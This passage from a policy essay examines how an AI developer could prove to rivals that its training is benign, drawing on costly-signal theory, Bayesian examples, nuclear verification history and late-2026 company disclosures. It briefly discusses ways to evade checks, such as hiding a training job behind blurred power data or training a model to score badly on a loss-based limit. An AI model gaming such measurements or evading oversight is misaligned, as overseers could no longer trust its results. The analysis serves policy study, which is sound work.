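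Westover and Sheffield accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy to measure perfectly. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt work that speeds up AI, and they treat jobs that need little computing as negligible. Both choices make sense for limiting the pace of AI, but the second doesn't suit Tarn's claim, because it would also treat a harmful fine-tuning job of 17 chip-hours as negligible. The share of compute used on capabilities also doesn't show whether the work is benign, since a company that uses 66 percent might build nothing worse than coding assistants, while one that uses 20 percent might put part of it toward developing a weapon.

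### Does a rival need to know the purpose?

A rival that mainly fears being overtaken may not care what Tarn intends. It would object to Tarn gaining a decisive lead even if Tarn meant well, and it would tolerate almost anyone having a model too weak to do serious damage. Tarn would then only need to show that its runs had stayed below a dangerous level, which is far easier than proving a motive.

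Aarne and Petrie are similarly pragmatic about which chips need oversight. They consider any technical threshold imperfect but feasible, and want states to monitor and renegotiate it. They accept that malicious people could probably still get small amounts of unmonitored compute. They are concerned with the most powerful models, which they think are the most likely source of danger to international security. This focus suits a rival that fears falling behind, but is much less useful to one that fears a particular cyberattack or pathogen, because a modest model might be enough for either.

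Even a verified rule may miss what policymakers worry about, as Baker and colleagues warn. If Tarn's ceiling counted only the operations that update weights, it would leave out the rollouts, which could be half the total. The ceiling could also become too loose as training methods improve. If developers learned to get twice as much from each operation every year, a ceiling of 2 × 10^26 operations set in 2026 would permit a model in 2028 that would have taken 8 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026.

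Better rules would not require a completely new verification system. Baker and colleagues point out that much of the work is the same under any rule, because the verifier must identify the models, data and code before running whatever tests it wants on them. If Tarn kept the full transcript of the Ohio run, an auditor could apply a new test to Tarn-3 years later, provided Tarn was still willing to open the files.

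## Does openness that nobody returns persuade a rival?

Suppose Tarn publishes good evidence for a claim an auditor can check, such as a ceiling on operations. Its rival has promised nothing, publishes nothing, and knows that Tarn chose what to show. Scholars of international relations have studied a similar problem for decades. They ask how a state can convince a suspicious opponent that it means no harm when a state that did mean harm would give the same assurances.

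### The security dilemma

A state that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbour feel less safe. The neighbour then arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer, although neither wanted to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Similarly, Tarn's rival might build a larger cluster because it fears what Tarn is training, and Tarn might then expand because it fears the cluster.

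Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute over whether harmless states can avoid competing with each other. Offensive realists hold that they can't, because states have to assume the worst about each other's intentions. Their critics reply that a harmless state should always be able to find a signal that gives up enough to convince others but not so much that it is too risky to send. Yoder and Haynes add that both sides rely heavily on theory because there is little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

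Tarn's rival doesn't need to be certain. Suppose that slowing down would gain it 1 unit if Tarn is honest, because it could spend less and take more care, but would cost it 4 units if Tarn has a hidden programme. If p is the probability that Tarn is honest, the rival should slow down when:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

This works out to p > 0.8. The more a rival would lose from a mistake, the more trust it would need.

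### Signals a liar would not send

Tarn would say its training is harmless whether or not that was true, because saying so requires no sacrifice. A costly signal is an act that persuades because a party with bad intentions would have to give up too much to imitate it. James Fearon's 1997 article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* distinguishes two kinds. A sender can sink costs, accepting a loss now whatever happens later, or tie its hands, so that it suffers a loss only if it breaks its word. Fearon was writing about threats, where a leader wants to show a willingness to fight, and concluded that leaders do better on average by tying their hands.

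Tying hands also looks better for Tarn. If it sealed its Ohio site and accepted a training run 12 to 16 days longer, it would sink a cost, but it would lose just as much time if it had a secret model. A statement in a financial filing burdens a company very little if it is true but could ruin the company if it is false. A chip enclosure that destroys the chip when somebody breaks in works similarly. But the filing ties Tarn's hands only if somebody could discover a lie.

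A step that burdens everyone equally can still separate the honest from the dishonest if the honest have more to gain by taking it. In the model from Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

Suppose that if Tarn published, it would lose 3 units in leaked know-how and engineers' time, and would have a 40 percent chance of persuading the rival to slow down. If an honest Tarn values a mutual slowdown at 10 units, its expected gain is 4, which exceeds the loss, so it publishes. If a dishonest Tarn values the slowdown at only 5, its expected gain is 2, so it stays silent and the rival can tell the two apart. But a dishonest Tarn might plan to race ahead while the rival slowed, and might value that opportunity at 15 units. Its expected gain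 would then be 6, so it would publish too, and the rival would learn nothing. The evidence would be convincing only if it were so hard to fake that a dishonest developer would expect to lose more than 6 units by publishing it, including the risk of exposure.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin cooperating when neither side trusts the other. One superpower would take a series of small conciliatory steps by itself. It would announce each step in advance, carry it out on schedule, and invite the opponent to respond without making the step depend on a response. The steps should be easy for the opponent to check and should continue for some time even if the opponent does nothing. The superpower should take larger risks only if the opponent responds, never weaken its own ability to retaliate, and resist firmly if the opponent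 takes advantage.

Tarn could follow much of this advice. It might publish the compute behind Tarn-3 in January, open its training records to an auditor in March and add outside power meters in May, announcing the whole schedule at the start. But Osgood was advising a country with a nuclear arsenal, which could take small risks because an attacker would still face retaliation. Tarn has no such deterrent. It relies on its lead and its secrets, and openness may give away some of both. Osgood's steps also stop getting larger if the other side never responds, so his plan gives a lone developer a reason to start opening up but not to continue indefinitely.

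### How far should a rival change its mind?

Imagine 200 developers, of which 100 are benign and 100 have a hidden programme. A rival that can't tell them apart gives each one a 50 percent chance of being benign. Suppose that a benign developer publishes evidence with probability 0.6, since some stay silent to protect their secrets, and that a developer with a hidden programme publishes with probability 0.3. Then 60 benign developers and 30 dishonest ones publish, so 60 of the 90 publishers are benign. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the same result:

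(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 67 percent

Now suppose that an auditor would expose most false evidence before publication, making it much harder for developers with a hidden programme to publish. If only 6 of the 100 dishonest developers manage to publish, 60 of 66 publishers are benign, and the rival's confidence that a publisher is benign rises to 91 percent. The benign developers act as before, so the evidence is more persuasive only because it is harder to fake. With the 80 percent threshold from the earlier example, the rival would keep racing in the first case and slow down in the second.

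| Rival's belief that the developer is benign | If a dishonest developer publishes with probability 0.3 | If a dishonest developer publishes with probability 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| After publication, starting from 50% | 67% | 91% |
| After publication, starting from 10% | 18% | 53% |
| After silence, starting from 50% | 36% | 30% |

A hostile state might initially put the chance that the training is benign nearer to 10 percent than 50. Even the stronger evidence would then raise its estimate only to about 50 percent, a large change, but probably not enough to change its policy. Publishing nothing also makes observers more suspicious of a developer, and slightly more so when evidence is hard to fake. They would draw the same inference about a rival that publishes nothing, but only if they expect honest developers to publish.

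A false story that survived one audit will probably survive the next audit of the same kind, so a second report would probably add less evidence than an independent one. An independent report with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 would raise the probability from 67 percent to 80. Tarn would do better to add a different type of evidence than to publish the same table every fortnight.

The calculation also assumes that the evidence would catch a hidden programme wherever it was. Suppose instead that half of the 100 dishonest developers keep their programme at a declared site, where evidence is hard to fake, and half keep it in an unknown building. Only 3 of the first 50 publish. The other 50 have nothing to hide at the declared site, so they publish as often as benign developers do, and 30 of them publish. The rival's belief that a developer who publishes is benign would then rise to only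 65 percent, and even perfect evidence about the declared sites could not raise it above 67 percent.

### Access shows more than compliance

To make its evidence harder to fake, Tarn usually has to let outsiders see more. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to agreements on weapons, which are rare even though they could save both sides the resources wasted in an arms race. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. In some cases no level of access meets both conditions. For example, an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn where its air defences are weak.

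The same applies to Tarn. A rival could use a list of Tarn's chips to choose which sites to sabotage. A transcript of the Ohio run shows how Tarn trains its models, and an inspector who talks to the engineers may learn which experiments failed. A competitor would pay well to know that, because it could then skip those experiments.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, outsiders need closer access to detect a violation. If the technology is also used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, that access exposes more unrelated information. AI has both problems, because harmless and dangerous training look alike from outside and a single data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army.

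Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that in AI, solving one of these problems can make another worse. More access gives more assurance but exposes valuable information, and limiting that exposure brings back doubt. Better AI tools help the verifier detect violations, but also infer things it was never meant to learn. Domestic opponents can then use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

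In Tarn's case, the cycle might begin with a rival that finds monthly electricity totals too vague. Tarn releases detailed recordings of the current, since these can show when chips are training. The rival uses them to confirm the declared run, but also to work out how long each training step took and how often the run crashed. Tarn then blurs the recordings, which makes it possible to hide a job, and politicians in the rival's country say the blurring proves their point. If Daley is right, better instruments alone will not end this argument. Daley cites the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept.

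Some people would rather accept the exposure. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them about their work and examine the machines by hand. This would make a training run much harder to hide, and it needs no new cryptography. But Tarn would be giving its rival's inspectors nearly everything a spy could want, and would get no access to the rival's laboratories in return.

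Confidential methods, such as a sealed rerun that releases only a pass or a fail, might relax the trade-off because they verify a fact without revealing the data behind it. They would also slow Daley's cycle, because even very good software can infer little from a pass or a fail. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes that enough preparation, including the development of private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware, would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has handled successfully.

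These methods hide the contents of a computation better than they hide the facts around it. The rival would still learn where the chips are, roughly how many Tarn has and when Tarn was training. The rival would also have to trust the machine that issues the verdict, so these methods ease the trade-off more for a competitor than for a hostile state.

### The case for going first

Governments can't agree to verify AI training until somebody works out how to do it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends building an early, incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will. Harack and colleagues argue that early research can make later agreements cheaper and less worrying for national security. If Tarn ran such a system for a year, it would learn how often honest records fail to match, how many staff an audit needs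 and which measurements leak too much. A government negotiating under pressure in 2028 would find those answers much more useful than another design on paper.

A working example could also undermine the common excuse that verification is impossible or ruinously expensive. Developers can say this as long as none of them has let outsiders check a large training run. If Tarn showed that it could submit to an audit and still release a competitive model, customers and regulators might ask its competitors why they had not done the same. OpenAI and then Anthropic set a small precedent when they published charts of pretraining loss in late 2026. However, Anthropic gave up very little by publishing its own, and both companies answer to the same American public. Embarrassment is unlikely to work as well on a Chinese developer, whose customers and regulators may never demand such an audit.

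Tarn could also share its methods without revealing its models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks, but it identifies verification research as one of the more suitable areas. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for sharing safety tests because, although the United States may lead in them now, Chinese researchers are inventive and the next advance could come from either country. China also has four years' experience with detailed AI regulation, including compulsory registration and testing of models. If Beijing wanted to return Tarn's openness, it might therefore find it easier to share what its regulators know than to wait for a Chinese company to volunteer.

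Informal checks might build some confidence even if neither government signs a formal promise. Aarne and Petrie count unilateral and informal steps, as well as treaties, as part of international governance. A Chinese laboratory could rerun Tarn's published tests or examine a sample of its measuring devices. Scientists on both sides would also get to know the people they might later have to call about an ambiguous result.

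These benefits are more plausible than one company's disclosure changing a rival state's policy. Most of them don't require persuading the rival, because the engineering lessons are useful even if it doubts Tarn's honesty.

### The case for waiting

If the rival never responds, Tarn can stop publishing, but the rival keeps what it has already learned. Tarn loses the most when it reveals something that helps a competitor train better models, such as the order of the data or the settings of a successful run. Commitments and sealed tests would reveal much less, so this objection applies mainly to careless forms of openness.

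Openness may also fail because the rival never wanted to slow down. Daley writes that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." In the earlier example, the rival gained 1 unit by slowing down when Tarn was honest. If it would lose 2 units instead, because it wants to win the race and not merely avoid losing, it should keep racing even if it is certain that Tarn is honest. Proof that Tarn had slowed down might even encourage it to keep racing, since the race would be easier to win. Tarn's restraint also covers only Tarn, and Aarne and Petrie point out that most real policy goals require some assurance about all the relevant developers.

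One-sided openness could also create false comfort. NIPP (2026), a study from an American defence think tank, argues that Washington becomes so attached to the process of arms control that, to protect it, it hesitates to act on violations and keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. This argument is weaker against one-sided openness, because there is no agreement to protect and Tarn's rival has given up nothing. But after vouching for Tarn in ten reports, its auditors might similarly be tempted to explain away a strange reading in the eleventh. Readers of many clean reports might also forget that the reports covered only two sites.

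The rival may be most interested in what the exchange reveals about Tarn's progress. In July 2026, Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued the planned safety talks because they could offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing has the same reason to value American openness. Safety talks can still do good when both sides are also gathering intelligence, but Tarn should assume that a foreign reader will study its disclosures for signs of progress and vulnerability as well as for reassurance.

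### Leaders and laggards

The value of openness depends on who is ahead. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would warn each other before starting any very large training run. Both could want this if each expected the other to keep developing AI and neither expected a small lead to last. But if a big enough lead would bring lasting dominance, the leader would have no incentive to join, because warning the other side would weaken its advantage. The country that was behind might still welcome the deal.

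The evidence that rivals most want is also the evidence that its owner has most reason to withhold, which is a problem for one-sided proof. If Tarn leads the field, rivals want to know what it is training in Ohio, and any detail could help them catch up. If Tarn is far behind, it has fewer secrets worth stealing, but few rivals worry about what it trains. It may also prefer to hide how far behind it is, since investors, customers and enemies could exploit its weakness.

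Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said publicly in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought that China was probably many years behind in building its own AI chips. A government that holds both views is likely to think that disclosure by the leading country helps its rival.

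*America First*, an essay from August 2026, asks whether the United States could slow its AI development by itself. The need to coordinate with China comes from the fear that China would otherwise overtake it, so a country with a secure lead could slow down without anyone's agreement. If so, it could also safely share some information about its work. It has a further reason to reassure its rivals if it takes seriously the warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that frightened rivals may sabotage the most advanced project. But its lead can shrink while it holds back, so it would have to keep measuring that lead.

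Vaynman, in a later book on arms control, adds that states' willingness to accept monitoring can change with domestic politics. A change of leader or social unrest makes a rival's future behaviour uncertain. States that had relied on informal understandings may then hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, while those that had expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive checks. Tarn can't choose when this happens, but it can have a tested method ready.

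### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments are now talking about AI, but their public agreements cover warnings and human control, not checks on what anyone trains. They held a first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president.

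Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI safety again in Beijing in May 2026. Stan (2026) writes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing, and that Beijing later dismissed the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. At the next summit, in Washington in September, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which included plans for another exchange in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

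Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterward, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's describes a way for either side to check the other's compliance. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

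Disputes over chips also remained unresolved, and Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to chips three days before the summit. This makes Tarn's task harder, because Beijing will judge a company's reassurance alongside the actions of the company's government. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Even a friendly government might not know what to do with Tarn's evidence. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both the United States and China. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience in testing advanced models, but it has no power over their release, and companies work with it voluntarily. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, with up to 30 days' access before release, but it is also voluntary. In China, several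 agencies have partial responsibility, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. If Tarn sent Beijing a signed report on the Ohio run, there might be no official with both the expertise to understand it and the authority to act on it.

Asia Society therefore expects progress to take at least one to two years and to begin with narrow measures on dangers both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Tarn's best contribution to such talks might be a sealed test showing that Tarn-3 can't help anyone make a pathogen. Diplomats could discuss that more easily than four months of power readings, and it would reveal less about how Tarn trains its models.

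Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026, American, European and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the United States and China could verify commitments on AI. The paper examines how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It doesn't present any of these as ready for an agreement. The methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry. The researchers also want both sides to be able to trust the research itself. A developer acting alone could help by offering a working data centre for joint tests, although its own government might not let the Chinese engineers in.

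## What happened when states and companies went first?

States have made one-sided gestures about secret weapons before. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear bombs for a year and a half, but the United States refused to do the same. The Soviets later let American politicians photograph a suspicious radar. When the United States withdrew thousands of warheads without waiting for a treaty, the Soviet Union matched the step within eight days. South Africa admitted to having built nuclear bombs that it had already taken apart. AI companies began making similar gestures in late 2026.

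### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped his country's nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and that the United States needed to keep testing. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

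The United States could check most of the moratorium without Soviet help, because distant seismometers record the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion. Very small tests left some doubt, because they can look like minor earthquakes or quarry blasts. Seismometers close to the test site would reduce that doubt, but the two governments had never agreed to install any.

A private group, the American environmental organisation Natural Resources Defense Council, acted first by signing an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986. American seismologists took their own instruments to three places around the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, and the first station began recording in July. The recordings helped them work out how well the local rock carries seismic waves, and so how small an explosion they might be able to detect. The project also showed that the Soviet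 government would accept American instruments on its soil, which it had resisted for decades.

But the Americans needed their hosts' permission to run their instruments. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after a pause of almost 19 months, and required the Americans to switch off their instruments during its tests. Tarn could likewise require an auditor to switch off a power meter.

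The moratorium failed to stop American testing. It did have some effect in Congress, where the House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to cut off money for most tests if the Soviet Union also held back, but the House dropped the measure in October, before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik. Monitoring continued after the moratorium ended. In 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site with its own equipment, and in 1990 both ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of tests, with new verification rules. Matthew Evangelista's history *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives networks of scientists much of the credit for changes in Soviet policy. It is hard to say how much the three stations contributed, since the governments had their own reasons to negotiate.

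### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let each superpower build new early-warning radars only at the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep inland might help direct a forbidden missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

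In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the House of Representatives tour the site with their staff and journalists. They took photographs inside the buildings and found an unfinished, poorly built installation. It lacked the protection they expected in a radar meant to direct a battle, and they came to doubt the most alarming American theory, that this was its purpose. The visit did not change the Reagan administration's position, because its complaint was about the radar's location and orientation, which satellites had already established.

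The Soviet Union suspended construction the following month but did not admit a violation. The United States made clear that it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty and said the leadership had needed years to learn the whole truth about it. The Soviet Union then dismantled the radar.

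The visit gave outsiders details that no satellite could supply, but American pressure probably did more to bring about the admission two years later. The case also gives rivals reason to be careful about even sincere assurances. If Shevardnadze's account is right, Soviet leaders had repeated a false explanation without knowing all the facts. Company executives might do the same if their employees deceived them.

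### Eight days in 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but American officials worried about who would control the thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, spread across a country that was breaking up. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked Moscow to take similar steps but did not wait for a promise. Gorbachev announced matching measures on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

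These measures, known as the presidential nuclear initiatives, led to some of the largest reductions in the history of arms control. Neither side gave the other a right to count or inspect anything. Outsiders did not know the starting number, since estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ran from about 12,000 weapons to almost 22,000. If Russia had destroyed 10,000, it could have had anywhere from about 2,000 to 12,000 left. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, but without inspections nobody could check.

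Susan Koch's study *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012) describes how the White House prepared the plan in about three weeks. It could move that quickly partly because Bush gave up little that he still wanted. Much of the artillery was meant for fighting a Soviet army that was already leaving central Europe. Gorbachev also had good reason to collect weapons from republics that might soon be independent.

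Mistaken trust was also unlikely to be disastrous, because each side kept thousands of long-range weapons. In the earlier example, Tarn's rival had to be 80 percent sure of Tarn's honesty because it would lose 4 units if its trust was misplaced. If it would lose only 0.5, it could slow down once it was more than 33 percent sure. Bush and Gorbachev could manage without verification because they, too, had relatively little to lose from misplaced trust. A rival would have much more to lose if it expected a secret AI project to decide the whole contest.

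### South Africa counts its uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and began a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme, and workers dismantled the bombs and melted down their highly enriched uranium. In July 1991 the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material, without mentioning that some of it had been in bombs. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until 24 March 1993, after officials had destroyed most of the programme's technical documents.

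The inspectors could weigh the uranium on South Africa's list, but they also had to find out whether the country had made more and hidden it. The government offered them access to any place at any time, within reason. The inspectors interviewed people who had worked on the bombs, visited the former weapons buildings, and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. They also used the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium it could have produced.

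Such an estimate is possible because enrichment sorts uranium without destroying it. The uranium-235 (the kind that bombs need) in the raw material should equal the amount in the product plus the amount in the leftovers. For example, a hypothetical plant that used 150 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, would have started with about 1,067 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant declares 400 kilograms of product at 90 percent purity, the product contains 360 kilograms of uranium-235 and the leftovers should contain 707, or 0.47 percent of their weight. If inspectors measure the leftovers at 0.45 percent instead, about 33 kilograms are missing, and the IAEA treats 25 as roughly enough for a bomb. A discrepancy of two hundredths of a percentage point could therefore mean either a hidden weapon or a slightly inaccurate instrument.

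South Africa's first figures did not balance either, and the inspectors investigated for a long time before they judged the plant's likely output consistent with the declaration. Three of them, Adolf von Baeckmann, Garry Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, wrote in *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995) that the team had found no sign that the list was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme had survived. This did not prove that nothing was missing. The IAEA did not reach its broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use, until 2010.

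South Africa had no nuclear rival that could respond in kind. It gained an easier return from international isolation, and in 1996 African states signed a treaty making the continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Openness also did it unusually little harm, because it had abandoned the programme and no longer needed the secrets. Tarn, by contrast, would have to open its records while still using the methods described in them.

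### Six weeks at Anthropic

The AI companies that went first in November 2026 were still competing. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter on the post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

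If Anthropic led an American competitor by three months, a six-week delay could use up almost half of that lead. But Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates the same six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5 to 7 percent of that time, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

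Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research could matter more if the company kept it up. Lifland's group estimates that doing so would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because the company's researchers could keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both forecasts rely on the same model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

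A rival would find Anthropic's six-week delay very hard to check. Anthropic's chips can stay busy with other research while the training run waits, so satellite images or electricity readings would reveal little. Outsiders also never saw the original schedule, so they cannot tell whether the run would have begun in November. If Anthropic had published a hash of the schedule in the summer, it could now release the file and show the date it had written down. Even that would not be conclusive, because a company planning such a gesture could have chosen a date it never meant to keep.

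Evaluators inside the company could look at the job records. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for other companies, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since urged the industry to take similar steps. An earlier assessment suggests how much of what they learn might reach a rival. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still say which important evidence it could not discuss. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and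 Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together.

By 5 December, five days after the announcement, no competitor appeared to have postponed a run in response. That was far too soon to call the gesture a failure.

### Two charts in twelve days

OpenAI got a response when it published its record of pretraining loss, going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Its chief scientist released the record on 22 November. Pachocki (2026) acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify publishing them. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.7,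 which means that on average the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 2.7 equally likely ones.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

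Anthropic published its own chart on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI's, but did not accept the proposed restraint. Embarrassment may have contributed to the decision to publish. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Kaplan writes of being eager to collaborate on shared measures, but argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, is easy to game, and would push developers to rely even more on reinforcement learning if it were limited.

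The two charts are useful if both companies are honest, but outsiders, including a suspicious rival, can check very little in them. OpenAI measured its models on its private source code, and nobody else has that code or the unfinished models that the company tested. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic also used its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, and can't tell which company was ahead.

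Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a common dataset and measure every leading developer's models on it. This would make the figures comparable, but a company could still train a model to do badly on the test. Their example is a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test makes its loss infinite, since −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones probably exist, so auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

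Even honest companies might disagree about what counts as cheating. A developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to divide text into tokens differently, and either change could affect the measurement. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods but be unable to use them under the limit. If somebody leaked those methods, or a company broke the limit, progress could jump. They still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki does not name one.

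### Why did some rivals answer?

In these cases, what the other side wanted seems to have mattered more than how much the first side gave up. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing for almost 19 months, but Reagan's officials wanted to go on testing, and Soviet restraint gave them no reason to stop. Bush gave up weapons that were becoming less useful, and Gorbachev, who had his own reasons to gather up small nuclear weapons, responded in eight days. Four famous cases can't establish a rule, but they fit Daley's warning that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

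The companies' steps have fit the same pattern so far. Anthropic could publish a loss curve and look cooperative while giving up little, but a competitor that matched the training delay would lose time in a close race. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is meant to change competitors' incentives through pressure from recruits and customers. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that this encourages competitors to copy both the safety practices and the racing.

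Such pressure has little influence on Beijing. Lifland's group, which would go much further than Anthropic, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. The plan resembles Gorbachev's moratorium and carries the same risk that the other side continues.

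In the Soviet case, evidence that the Americans collected themselves had a more lasting effect. American scientists could study recordings from their own seismometers whatever they thought of Gorbachev's motives, and what they learned remained useful after the moratorium failed. The loss charts provide no such evidence, because each company took its own measurements. METR did examine Anthropic from the inside, but a competitor sees only what Anthropic let METR publish.

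### What chips don't leave behind

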